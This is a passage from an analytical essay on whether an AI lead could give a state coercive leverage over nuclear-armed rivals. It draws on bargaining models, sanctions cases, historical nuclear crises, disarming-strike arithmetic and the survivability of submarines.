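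The Berlin and Cuban crises test the second condition. American leaders knew that Soviet forces around Berlin were strong enough to take the western half of the city. But in 1961 the Soviet Union had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles. After the United States threatened nuclear war, Khrushchev dropped his ultimatum and built the Berlin Wall. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev removed his missiles. The United States had the local advantage, and one official estimated that at least 483 of its nuclear weapons would survive an all-out Soviet attack.

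In October 1962, Khrushchev changed his offers according to whether he expected the United States to invade Cuba. On 26 October, when his intelligence services expected an invasion, he offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade. When no attack came, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. He hurried to settle after Robert Kennedy warned the Soviet ambassador that preparations for an attack were moving quickly. Bowen argues that American nuclear superiority cannot explain these shifts. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines the Cuban crisis, Kargil and two other cases and likewise concludes that leaders found nuclear superiority irrelevant at best.

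Thirteen demands are too few to establish a general rule, and some of Bowen's judgements are debatable. He describes the planned attack on Cuba as only "somewhat limited", because it would have hit Soviet nuclear missiles. If Khrushchev had refused, Bowen could easily have judged the same plan too dangerous to meet the first condition. Khrushchev also received a secret promise that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, so the outcome was partly a trade. Luck played a part too, since a Soviet submarine crew nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

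### Which disputes limited force could change

A already has a second-strike force, so AI would help mainly with Bowen's first condition. Better targeting and planning might have given India the option of quick raids, which it lacked in 2002. A could use such abilities to take or hold a remote island, keep a sea route open, defeat B's forces in a third country or retake something B had just seized. In both successes that Bowen examined closely, the challenger wanted its rival to undo a recent move and left the rival's homeland alone.

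In a 1997 article that Bowen discusses, Barry Posen argued that the United States could still have won the 1991 Gulf War if Iraq had had nuclear weapons. But it would have had to limit its operations, he argued, because an attack aimed at overthrowing Saddam Hussein would have given him much more reason to use those weapons.

A might try to get around this limit by taking a territory in small pieces. But each piece is worth less than the whole, so it justifies less risk. If A's losses in a nuclear war would be 310 times the value of the territory, they would be 3,100 times the value of a tenth of it. A would then attack only if the risk of nuclear war was below about 0.03%, even if it was certain to win. Taking the territory in pieces therefore helps only if each step is at least ten times safer than seizing it all at once. B may also resist an early step because it expects the rest to follow.

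B is most likely to consider using nuclear weapons if A attacks its homeland, its government or the forces it relies on to retaliate. Nobody can be sure exactly what would push B to that point, and A could do it by winning too easily. General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said of the war in Ukraine that the better the Ukrainians did at driving out the Russians, the more likely Putin was to threaten to use a nuclear weapon.

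Schram's formula does not capture this effect, because it covers only accidental or unintended escalation and r falls towards 0 as A's victory becomes certain. Schram limits the model to disputes that neither side considers a matter of survival. AI superiority could make it hard to keep a war within that limit. If A had just destroyed B's forces around an island in two days, B's leaders would have to judge whether A would stop there, knowing that they probably couldn't stop A.

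## Economic and technological pressure without war

A state can pressure a rival without threatening war. It can refuse to sell the rival advanced technology, shut it out of markets, or grow rich enough to do without the rival's cooperation. None of this directly endangers anyone's cities, so the destruction a nuclear war would cause does not obviously weaken this kind of pressure. If AI made A's economy far more productive than B's, economic pressure might be the easiest way for A to use its lead to get better terms.

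### How each side fares without a deal

When each side would lose more from war than it could gain, the threat of war no longer affects the terms of a bargain, as in Powell's model. The terms then depend on what each side has while the dispute continues, which Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, calls its "inside option". In one of Muthoo's examples, divorce would be a disaster for both members of a married couple, so neither can credibly threaten to leave, and whoever suffers less from the quarrelling gets the better deal on housework.

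Suppose A and B are negotiating over trade and technology. Without an agreement, each gets benefits worth 0.4, and an agreement would add 0.2 by restoring lost trade. If they are equally patient, they split the extra 0.2 evenly and each gets 0.5. Now suppose AI makes A's economy grow, and A stops exporting its best technology to B. Without an agreement, A now gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2. An agreement still adds 0.2, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. A has gained 0.2, although its odds of winning a war and the costs of fighting one are the same as before.

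If s_A and s_B are what the two sides have without a deal, the rule is

x = s_A + (1 − s_A − s_B)/2 = 1/2 + (s_A − s_B)/2.

Only the gap between s_A and s_B matters. A gains 0.05 by making either itself 0.1 better off or B 0.1 worse off without a deal. A trade ban that makes each side 0.1 worse off gains A nothing, just as equal war costs cancelled out under Nash's rule.

In some disputes, an agreement creates a joint gain only if A has imposed sanctions that it can lift. If A and B each hold half the stake, and A's sanctions cost B 0.2 and A 0.05, lifting them is worth 0.25 to the two sides together. The formula gives A 0.575 of the stake. But A would be better off dropping the sanctions than keeping them forever without a deal, so B may decide to wait. A's threat to continue is more believable if A has a separate reason to keep the sanctions, such as slowing B's military development. A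 would then want more in return for lifting them.

### Who can afford to wait

If B needs a deal sooner than A does, B gets less of the gain from the deal. In the standard model of alternating offers, A's portion of the gain is B's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If A discounts the future at 4% a year and B at 12%, A gets three-quarters of the gain. With no-deal shares of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, A's share rises to 0.75, from 0.70 if the two were equally patient. A's share could not exceed 0.80, however patient A was.

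B can prepare for a long wait. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's supply of coal to defeat the miners' union. A government that expected technology sanctions could stockpile chips or pay for its own factories.

AI could also change whether B benefits from waiting. If A's lead grows every year, B can expect worse terms the longer it holds out, so it should settle early. If B thinks it will soon catch up, or that another country will sell it what A won't, it should hold out. Two governments could therefore agree about today's balance but fail to agree on terms because they expect different rates of AI progress.

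### North Korea and Russia

A roughly thousandfold economic advantage has given the United States little influence over North Korea on issues it cares about, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. By Muthoo's reasoning, North Korea should instead be easy to pressure, because he expects poor countries to be more eager for a deal and so to get worse terms.

This kind of leverage depends on how much B loses without a deal, so the size of A's economy is a poor measure of it. North Korea does most of its trade with China, so the United States has little trade of its own to withhold. North Korea's leaders can also shift much of the hardship onto its people.

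The outcome also depends on what A demands. Suppose Kim Jong Un values his nuclear arsenal at 0.5 and an end to sanctions at 0.2. He would not give up the arsenal to have sanctions lifted, but he could agree to a concession that he values at 0.1. Something like this happened after 2005, when the US Treasury acted against a bank in Macau and the authorities there froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea shut down its Yongbyon reactor in 2007, after it got the money back and received a promise of fuel aid. It kept its bombs, and by 2009 it was extracting plutonium again.

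Sanctions have not ended Russia's war in Ukraine either. Zadorozhnyy reports in *As peace talks continue, Putin signs budget locking in record military spending* (2026) that Russia's 2027 budget allocates 17.1 trillion rubles (about $206 billion) to defence, or 35% of all government spending. The budget also raises several taxes and projects a deficit of about 5 trillion rubles a year. These figures do not separate the cost of sanctions from the cost of the war, but they show that the government is willing to pay heavily for a policy it considers vital.

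Sanctions could still affect the terms of a peace. Russia has named their removal as one of its conditions for talks, according to RBC's *План мирных переговоров Европы по Украине предусматривает возможность ослабления санкций против России* (2026), a Russian report on Europe's negotiating plans. The European Union intends to insist on several conditions, including a peace agreement, before easing them. Moscow evidently values sanctions relief, but the prospect of it has not led Russia to withdraw from Ukraine.

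Neither case proves that nuclear weapons caused the pressure to fail. The sanctions imposed on Iraq in 1990 also failed to get it out of Kuwait, though it had no nuclear weapons. A US-led coalition then drove Iraq out by force, which would have been far more dangerous against a nuclear-armed state. Nuclear weapons may therefore weaken economic pressure mainly by making it harder to threaten force if the pressure fails.

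### Offering B a share of the benefits

A could instead offer B access to AI services, medicines or energy technology that B cannot develop itself. Suppose each side again has 0.4 without a deal, and sharing AI raises the total value of a deal from 1 to 1.4. They split the gain of 0.6 equally, so each gets 0.7. A does as well as it did by using pressure, but B gets 0.7 instead of 0.3 and has much less reason to resist.

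B might still refuse, because it could come to depend on A's systems. If losing access would later leave B with only 0.2, A could renegotiate the deal, and an even split of the gains would then give A 0.8 and B 0.6. B may prefer things it can keep, such as chips or copies of the AI models. B would trust these offers most, but A has the most reason to withhold them because they would reduce its lead.

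Economic offers may also have little value to a leader who wants something else. In November 2026 the Trump administration shelved plans to offer Russia business deals as an incentive to end the war, because Moscow had shown little interest, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Shelves Plans for Business Deals With Russia to End Ukraine War* (2026). The proposals included American investment in Russian oil and titanium and renewed pipeline gas sales to Europe, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Трамп отложил идею о бизнес-сделках США с Россией ради мира на Украине* (2026). Russian negotiators indicated that such offers would not soften Putin's position, and the Americans turned to territory and security instead. Advanced AI might be worth much more than these ventures, which would have begun only after the war, but a larger offer helps only if B's leaders are willing to give up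 the disputed policy for economic gain at all.

### Chip controls as containment

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls have not visibly changed China's position on Taiwan or on any other issue it considers vital. That is a poor test of the controls, because their main stated purpose was to limit China's military use of the technology.

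McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that states can use sanctions to contain a rival's military power. A state that expects to be overtaken may want to fight while it is still ahead, and sanctions that slow the shift in power can remove that motive. Such sanctions can succeed by preserving the status quo, even if the target changes none of its policies.

Chip controls could work this way if they kept B's AI industry from catching up. B's no-deal position would then be weaker in every later dispute, which would give A some leverage without an explicit demand. But A would lose this advantage if it traded the controls for a concession, so it has to choose between bargaining with them and keeping them to protect its lead.

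B can also worsen A's position. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. That autumn the Chinese and US governments suspended some of their measures against each other. A lead in AI would not protect A from such pressure unless it helped A replace the missing materials quickly.

### When economic pressure brings nuclear threats

Under the formula for no-deal shares, A always does better by making B worse off, but the formula leaves out what B might do to escape the pressure. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, a summary of McCormack and Pascoe's research, reports that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war while weak or overly destructive ones can raise it.

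Pakistan has come close to treating economic pressure as grounds for nuclear use. In *Report on Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*, the Italian physicists Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002) described its nuclear policy after meetings in Islamabad. According to Inter Press Service, their report listed India's "economic strangulation" of Pakistan among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, along with large-scale internal subversion.

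Nobody outside Pakistan's government can say how much pressure would meet that condition. Tasleem (2016), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Use Doctrine*, notes that Pakistan had never formally declared a doctrine, and that its officials thought ambiguity kept an enemy from exploiting gaps in their plans. An adversary that wanted to stay just below the limit would have to guess where it was.

In April 2025, after an attack in Kashmir, India suspended its part in the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share. Pakistan's government replied that water was a vital interest for its 240 million people. In a statement from its Press Information Department, it said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war and respond across the "complete spectrum of National Power". The Wire, an Indian news site, read this as a pointed reference to nuclear weapons.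 The threat covered stopping or diverting the water but not suspending the treaty, so India could still apply some pressure without crossing the line Pakistan had stated.

If 900 of A's warheads could reach B's cities, Powell's formula for resolve implies that B would accept only about a 1 in 90,000 risk of a nuclear strike to escape a restriction that mattered no more than a trade rule. The figure calculated earlier for saving its government was 25%. A could therefore raise the danger sharply by tightening the same sanctions until B's leaders expected to lose power. B also has options short of nuclear threats, such as sabotaging A's AI projects.

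Gradual pressure may be safer for A, partly because B would find it hard to judge how bad the outcome would be. Winter-Levy said in the interview that states know what nuclear war looks like, but find it much harder to picture life after another state wins the AI race. A government might therefore tolerate a slow loss of influence that it would resist if it happened all at once. But the same uncertainty could make a frightened government assume the worst.

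### Whether AI could create new kinds of coercion

Past sanctions may be a poor guide to what very advanced AI could do. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani for 80,000 Hours, asked whether a state with superintelligent AI could coerce other nuclear powers by economic, informational or cyber means, without using its own arsenal. Such a state might make products that no one else could copy, disrupt a rival's banks or persuade the rival's citizens to turn against their government.

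Winter-Levy accepted that new technologies might let states get around nuclear weapons, but he expected surviving second-strike forces to keep limiting what those states could do. He called the record of using sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that superior capabilities reliably produce political control, since the United States had vast economic and military advantages over the Taliban and still lost after two decades of war.

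The historical record supports this reply less well than B's ability to answer economic or digital pressure with a nuclear threat. No state has yet had the capabilities that Rodriguez described, and the war with the Taliban provides little evidence about deterrence because the Taliban had no nuclear weapons. But if A shut down B's power grid and demanded a change of government, B's survival would be at stake, and B would know what A wanted and whom to threaten.

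That answer depends on B recognising the pressure in time. If A's AI gradually won over B's officials or shaped what its citizens believed, B might never face a clear demand or be sure that A was responsible. A nuclear threat would then be hard to direct at anyone and harder to justify. B could try to protect itself by cutting off foreign information and technology, as North Korea has done, but it would lose many of the economic benefits of AI. A would also find this kind of influence hard to use in a negotiation. To extract a particular concession, A would normally have to tell B what it wanted, and B could then respond as it would to any other threat.

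## How complete a disarming threat must be

The kinds of pressure covered so far leave B able to destroy A's cities, and B can fall back on that ability if A demands too much. A disarming strike would remove that ability, so if A could credibly threaten one, B would have to choose between accepting A's terms and fighting a war without its nuclear weapons. The threat's credibility depends on how many warheads A would expect to hit its own cities despite the strike.

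### The last few warheads

Suppose that B has 300 warheads, about half as many as China has now. A tries to destroy them before launch or intercept them in flight, and each warhead independently has a 1% chance of getting through. On average, three arrive. The chance that none arrives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an attack that stops an average of 99% of B's warheads still has about a 95% chance of letting at least one through. If A reduces each warhead's chance to 0.1%, the average falls to 0.3 and the chance that none arrives rises to about 74%.

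Even a 74% chance of complete success may be too low. Under Powell's outside-option rule, A's threat is credible only if A would rather fight than keep what it has. Suppose A holds half the stake and is 95% likely to win the war, so that fighting would gain it 0.45 of the stake on average before counting its losses. If each warhead that arrives does A damage worth five times the stake, A will fight only if it expects fewer than 0.45/5, or 0.09, to arrive. Each of the 300 warheads must then have less than a 0.03% chance of getting through, or about 1 in 3,300.

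| Chance that each warhead arrives | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives | A's value for war | A's share under Powell's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | almost 0 | −149.05 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 3 | 5% | −14.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% | −0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.03% | 0.09 | 91% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All of A's leverage in this example comes from stopping the last 0.03% of the arsenal. Stopping 99.9% of the arsenal instead of 90% would spare A almost 30 nuclear explosions on average but would not change the settlement. The table leaves out conventional losses and the damage that A's own attack might do to its harvests and trade. Including these would make the limit stricter.

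The limit on how many expected warhead arrivals A could accept depends on the stake. On the earlier figures, the harm to A from a warhead that kills 100,000 people equals the value of a disputed territory, so A could accept up to 0.45 expected arrivals in a territorial dispute. In a dispute over a trade rule, the same harm is 100 times the value of the stake, so the limit is 0.0045. A government fighting for its own survival might accept 135 expected arrivals.

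The more warheads B has, the lower each one's chance of arriving must be for A to threaten B. If each arriving warhead would do A harm worth five times the stake, A could threaten a state with 60 warheads, as many as North Korea has, only when each had less than a 0.15% chance of arriving. For Russia, with 1,796 deployed long-range warheads, the chance would have to be below 0.005% per warhead.

A does not have to reach these levels with a single weapon. If a first strike destroyed 99% of the 300 warheads and interceptors stopped 97% of the rest, the expected number of arrivals would be 300 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.09. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the interceptors work equally well whether the strike goes well or badly.

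### Failures that spare many weapons at once

Warheads' chances of survival are linked because they share submarines, bases, communications and commanders, and because A would search for all of them with much the same sensors and software. If A's software misclassified decoys as real launchers, it might do so across the whole country. If B learned of the attack an hour early, it might move many of its missiles from their usual positions at once.

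Even a small chance of such a failure can turn war from a gain into a loss for A. Suppose A's engineers correctly estimate that each warhead has a 0.01% chance of arriving if the plan works, which makes war worth 0.80 to A. Now add a 1% chance that the plan fails in some general way and half the arsenal gets through. The expected number of arrivals rises from 0.03 to about 1.5, and A's value for war falls to about −6.7.

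A single submarine can have the same effect. If one carried 200 of B's warheads, the most that Winter-Levy said a submarine might carry, A would need the chance of missing it to be below 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200. To confirm that by testing, with 95% confidence, A would need about 6,700 realistic trials without a failure. It could not run even one full trial because, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a state cannot rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine, and testing malware on the rival's actual command network might look like the start of a war. A would have to rely on models of the target, which would be only as good as its knowledge of a very secret system.

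Shared failures don't always make an attack less attractive, however. Compare two plans that each let three of 300 warheads through on average. In the first, each warhead has an independent 1% chance of arriving. In the second, there is a 1% chance that all 300 arrive, and otherwise none do. Leaders who counted every city would value both plans at −14.05. Leaders who thought any nuclear hit was equally bad, at a cost of five times the stake, would value the first at −3.8 and the second at 0.90, so they might launch the second despite a 1% chance of destroying their country.

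### What partial protection is worth

Under Nash's rule, with war as the disagreement point, A can win the whole stake without being able to stop nearly every warhead. Its share rises by half of any reduction in its expected losses, until it has the whole stake. This rule suits a crisis that might turn into war by accident. Suppose a breakdown would have a 1% chance of leading to a nuclear exchange, in which each side could hit the other with 300 warheads, each doing damage equal to five times the stake. If their conventional forces were evenly matched, they would split the stake equally. If A then became able to stop ten of B's warheads, its expected loss would fall by half the stake and its share would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. Stopping twenty, less than 7% of B's arsenal, would give A everything.

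These gains depend on the two sides' losses being almost equal to begin with. If B valued the stake twice as much as A did, B's losses would count for half as much relative to the stake. A would then get nothing until it could stop 130 of the 300 warheads, and the whole stake once it could stop 170. That is still far below the 99.97% it needs under Powell's rule.

American strategists have had much the same disagreement for decades. Believers in mutual assured destruction are concerned with deliberate attack, the case Powell's rule covers. They hold that once both sides can do unacceptable damage, the ability to do more brings no advantage (summarised in Carnegie Endowment 2023). In the Stimson Center's report, Christopher Preble and Lucas Ruiz therefore want the United States to have a survivable force that can do unacceptable damage, and nothing more. They think anything more suggests an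 intention to attack and leads rivals to build more weapons.

Advocates of damage limitation think more about crises and what happens if deterrence fails. They value each enemy warhead the United States could destroy, because destroying it would save lives in a war and the ability to do so might make American leaders firmer beforehand. A bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded in 2023 that the United States needed a larger nuclear force, a different mix of weapons, or both to face Russia and China.

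In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) gives the most explicit theory of how superiority helps. He starts from brinkmanship and argues that a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. It can therefore run a greater risk of war and is more likely to get its way, even if its rival has a secure second-strike force. In the formula used earlier, resolve is 1/(1 + c), where c is how much worse a strike is than backing down. If each arriving warhead did harm equal to five times the stake, cutting expected arrivals from 300 to 30 would raise the risk A would accept from about 0.07% to 0.66%. If the stakes were equal and B still faced 300 of A's warheads, A would be about ten times as resolute as B.

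Such an advantage would help A little if B cared much more about the outcome. In the earlier example, B's government was fighting for survival and would accept a 25% risk, whereas A valued removing that government only as much as a territory. To become equally resolute, A would have to stop 99% of B's warheads, cutting arrivals from 310 to 3. That is easier than what the outside-option rule requires but still close to complete disarmament.

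Kroenig's theory also depends on damage rising with the number of warheads. In a roundtable on his later book, hosted by the scholarly network H-Diplo, Charles Glaser objects that the weaker side could still cause the stronger side's society to collapse. If 30 warheads were enough to do that, cutting the number from 300 to 30 would not increase the stronger side's resolve. A commentary on the political science site Good Authority likewise notes that Kroenig's conclusion follows from an assumption that believers in mutual assured destruction reject. The two camps therefore disagree about both how war would start and whether a smaller nuclear war would be much less terrible than a larger one.

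Critics of the traditional view reply that governments have acted as if the nuclear balance matters. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several studies that describe states constantly trying to offset their rivals' nuclear advantages and to make their rivals' forces less survivable. In *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, Debs (2026) raises the possibility that Washington spent heavily during the Cold War on efforts that did not work. In his model, the nuclear balance can matter militarily and perhaps even offer an escape from the stalemate, but greater capability makes a state unambiguously safer only in narrow circumstances. If greater capability strengthens the advantage of striking first, or if the stalemate is fragile, it may bring better peaceful terms, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

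### A first-strike threshold and the AGI race

The economist David Tan has compared the decision to launch a nuclear first strike with the decision to deploy AGI before a rival does. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Here I is the cost of the attempt, π is the chance that it destroys the rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate, and D is the cost of retaliation. The formula comes from setting the expected value of attacking, πV − (1 − π)D − I, equal to the value of waiting under the status quo, which is 0.

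If attempting a first strike costs 1 and retaliation after a failed strike costs 100, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only for a prize worth at least 102. At a 90% chance of success the threshold falls to about 12, and at 99% to about 2. If retaliation costs 1,000, the thresholds are 1,002, about 112 and about 11. Raising the cost of retaliation always makes a first strike harder to justify, as believers in deterrence would expect.

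With a gain of 0.45 from success, retaliation costing five times the stake and no other cost, A needs π to be about 92%. This is close to the result from counting warheads, where 0.09 expected arrivals meant a 91% chance that none got through. The formula is cruder because it assumes a strike either succeeds completely or brings the full cost D, so an attack that let one warhead through would count the same as one that let 300 through.

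Tan argues that a race to AGI lacks this restraint. D now stands for the harm from a misaligned AGI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and π is the chance that the first AGI is safe. If it is unsafe, both states suffer, whichever of them built it. Each state compares leading with following, and because the expected catastrophe is the same in both cases, it cancels out. The threshold for deploying first becomes

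V* = I/((1 − 2S)π),

where S is the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. With S at 0, I at 1 and an even chance of safety, each state would deploy once AGI was worth more than 2, even if a catastrophe would cost 100. Deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because competition pushes both states to deploy although each expects to lose by it. A worse catastrophe makes this range wider without making either state wait.

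The argument treats AGI as close to winner-takes-all, with S near 0. Tan states that there is "no credible threat of a second strike" in the AGI race, because the first state to build a safe AGI would dominate the other in every domain. But if the other state has nuclear weapons, the leader would face no second strike only if it could find, disable or intercept nearly all of them. Tan's claim assumes that it could, which winning the race does not by itself show.

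Suppose instead that B's weapons survive A's success. A might still deploy AGI, since B would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over deployment alone, but A could not safely use it to overthrow B's government. B would keep its independence and perhaps much of its influence, so S would be well above 0. If S were 0.25, the threshold for deploying first would double from 2 to 4. If S were 0.5, being first would bring no advantage and the suicide region would disappear. Tan reaches the same result for a treaty that shares the benefits of AGI. A secure second-strike force could partly substitute for such a treaty, because it would protect some of what the loser already had.

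This would not remove every reason to race. The leader might still gain markets, allies and a stronger conventional military. A government that expected AGI to defeat its deterrent would also behave as if S were 0, even if it was wrong. Tan also assumes that a catastrophe would cost both sides the same and leaves unequal costs to later research.

### Nuclear superiority in past crises

Kroenig tested his theory on a data set of 52 nuclear crisis dyads, in which each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side. States with larger arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win. The relationship held after he controlled for conventional strength and for how states get into nuclear crises. He also found some support for the idea that the side with more at stake tends to win.

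Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-examined the data, which cover 1946 to 2001, in *Survivability not Superiority* (2013). The 52 observations should be treated as 26 pairs, because one side's victory usually means the other's defeat, but the original analysis mistakenly sorted them into 17 groups. In the original results, an association this strong would have arisen by chance about 0.3% of the time if superiority made no difference. Correcting the error raised this to 3.9%, and a better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 7.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

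They also questioned which cases belonged in the data. The data included France as a nuclear participant in the 1961 Berlin crisis, although it had no usable weapons until 1964. Israel was included as a nuclear state in the Six-Day War crisis, although the CIA's director told American officials in May 1967, shortly before the war, that there were no nuclear weapons in the area. Estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals overlapped so much that nobody could be confident which country was superior in 1999 or 2001. With so few crises in the data, a handful of such decisions can change the result.

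Higgins and colleagues found that an assured second-strike force predicted victory more consistently than a larger arsenal did, though they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so little data. Their finding fits the view that an arsenal's survivability matters more than its size. Little can be inferred from either result about a state that could disarm its rival almost completely, because a larger arsenal does not necessarily give a state that ability.

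In the same journal issue as Kroenig's article, Sechser and Fuhrmann rejected the claim that nuclear superiority helps in crisis bargaining. They studied compellent threats, which demand that a rival change what it is doing or give something up, and found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to succeed with them. *Standoffs*, a chapter from their later book, gives a reason. A target concedes if it expects to lose anyway or if resistance would hurt too much, and nuclear weapons are of limited use for seizing what the coercer wants.

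Kroenig (2013) replied in a blog post that almost nothing predicted success in their data, not even conventional strength or the stakes. In 10 of 29 versions of their analysis, having nuclear weapons was associated with less success. He thought this pointed to a flaw in the data. He also complained that they had ignored decades of work on brinkmanship, which starts from the premise that nuclear threats are hard to make credible.

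Bargaining theory offers another explanation for the weak results, which is that a stronger state can demand more. If a weak state demands a tenth of the stake and a strong one demands half, both might succeed 30% of the time, but the strong state gains five times as much. Equal success rates for nuclear and non-nuclear states therefore don't prove that nuclear weapons provide no leverage. Kroenig's outcome measure has a similar weakness because it records whether a state won but not how much. In addition, no crisis occurs in Powell's model if one side is clearly more resolute, so the clearest cases of leverage may be missing from both data sets.

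The studies also cover different outcomes. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it has, as the United States did in Berlin, whereas a compellent threat succeeds only if the rival changes its behavior. Superiority could help a state hold its position without helping it compel a rival. Glaser adds that in many of the crises leaders never considered using nuclear weapons, in which case the number of warheads could hardly have decided the result.

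### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

From August 1945 until it tested its first bomb in August 1949, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons with which to strike American cities. If immunity from nuclear retaliation were enough for coercion, American leverage should have been greatest in these years.

The United States got very little from the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. Soviet leaders did not allow the free elections that the United States wanted in Eastern Europe, and communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The Soviet government rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have kept the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. In June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

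The American atomic monopoly may have worked as leverage in two cases. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946, and President Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without driving the Western powers out. But these B-29s were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift had kept the city supplied through the winter. At most, the monopoly helped the United States hold a position it already had in Berlin.

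A war would still have been very costly. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. It had also sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet forces in Germany could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. In the model's terms, c_A was high even without nuclear retaliation, and p was uncertain.

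An AI lead large enough to disarm B could also give A superior conventional forces, so the monopoly years probably understate, perhaps greatly, what a complete disarming capability would be worth. But they show that escaping nuclear retaliation is not enough if B can take something else that A values, such as an ally's territory.

### Having the ability, being believed and being willing

A's president might not trust an AI system even if it really could disarm B. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani asked whether a president who heard that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with "100% certainty" would accept this without question. The president's doubt counts in the same way as the chance of any other shared failure. If an error by the system would let 30 warheads through, each doing damage worth five times the stake, the president would have to be more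 than 99.7% sure that the system was right.

A state that could disarm its rival might still be unwilling to attack. The United States could have attacked the Soviet Union before 1949 without facing nuclear retaliation, and some Americans urged it to do so, but Truman rejected preventive war. Preble and Ruiz conclude in the Stimson Center's report that no American president who confronted nuclear war has thought that dominating every level of it was achievable or safe. A democratic government might also refuse to kill large numbers of people over a dispute that did not threaten it, even if it expected to gain from the attack.

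B's concessions depend on what it believes about both things. Suppose that A demands 0.95 of the stake, which would leave B with 0.05. If B refuses and A does nothing, B keeps 0.5. If A attacks and disarms it, B can expect only 0.05 of the stake from the war and loses ten times the stake in damage. B does better to concede if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above

0.45/(0.45 + 10), or about 4.3%.

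The chance that A would disarm B is the probability that A can do so multiplied by the probability that A would do so if it could. If B puts these at 30% and 10%, the chance is 3% and B should refuse. If B raises its estimate of A's willingness to 20%, the chance is 6% and B should concede.

A could therefore gain leverage by bluffing about a capability it did not have, if B took the bluff seriously enough. It could also gain nothing from a perfect capability if B did not know about it or was sure that A would never use it. The calculation assumes that B can only concede or wait, and that A would leave B alone after a concession. A government that suspected it was about to lose its deterrent might not accept either assumption.

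## Whether AI could make second-strike forces vulnerable

Whether A could disarm B depends largely on engineering. A would have to find B's submarines and mobile launchers, intercept any missiles it failed to destroy, and keep B's leaders from ordering retaliation in time. *The End of MAD* (Glaser 2025) describes a new debate over whether small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies will let major powers disarm each other. Recent studies mostly conclude that submarines and mobile missiles will stay hard to destroy. Critics reply that AI could speed up military research so much that past rates of progress are a poor guide.

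### Submarines

Submarines that carry long-range nuclear missiles survive because they are quiet and have a lot of water to hide in. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), American ones can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean and need little protection from other ships. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and leave from ports close to US allies, so they stay nearer home, in waters that their own aircraft, warships and mines can defend.

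A hunter usually listens for submarines with passive sonar, which picks up sound without making any. Submarines are now so quiet that even other submarines struggle to hear them, and in 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes, can find quieter targets. But a submarine can generally hear the pulses from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, so it has time to leave.

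AI could help find submarines by picking their faint sounds out of background noise, but false alarms limit how much it can help. A sensor searching a large area may test its data for a target thousands or millions of times an hour. If it makes a million tests an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 10,000, it will raise 2,400 false alarms a day, perhaps while looking for five submarines. Software that made a tenth as many errors would still raise 240. Operators can make the system less sensitive, but then it will miss more real submarines. AI can improve this trade-off, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached the sensor.

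A search would take time even with a perfect sensor, because a submarine can move into an area that the hunter has just checked. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of finding the submarine is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the total area the hunter has covered, counting repeats, divided by the size of the search area. One full search (n = 1) gives a 63% chance and three give 95%. In the earlier example of a submarine with 200 warheads, A could accept no more than a 0.045% chance of missing it, which would take almost eight full searches. A would then have to keep track of this submarine while looking for the others.

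Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. The improvement would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", and Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. He thinks the new technologies will do more to protect them than to threaten them, partly because a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near home than off a distant rival's coast.

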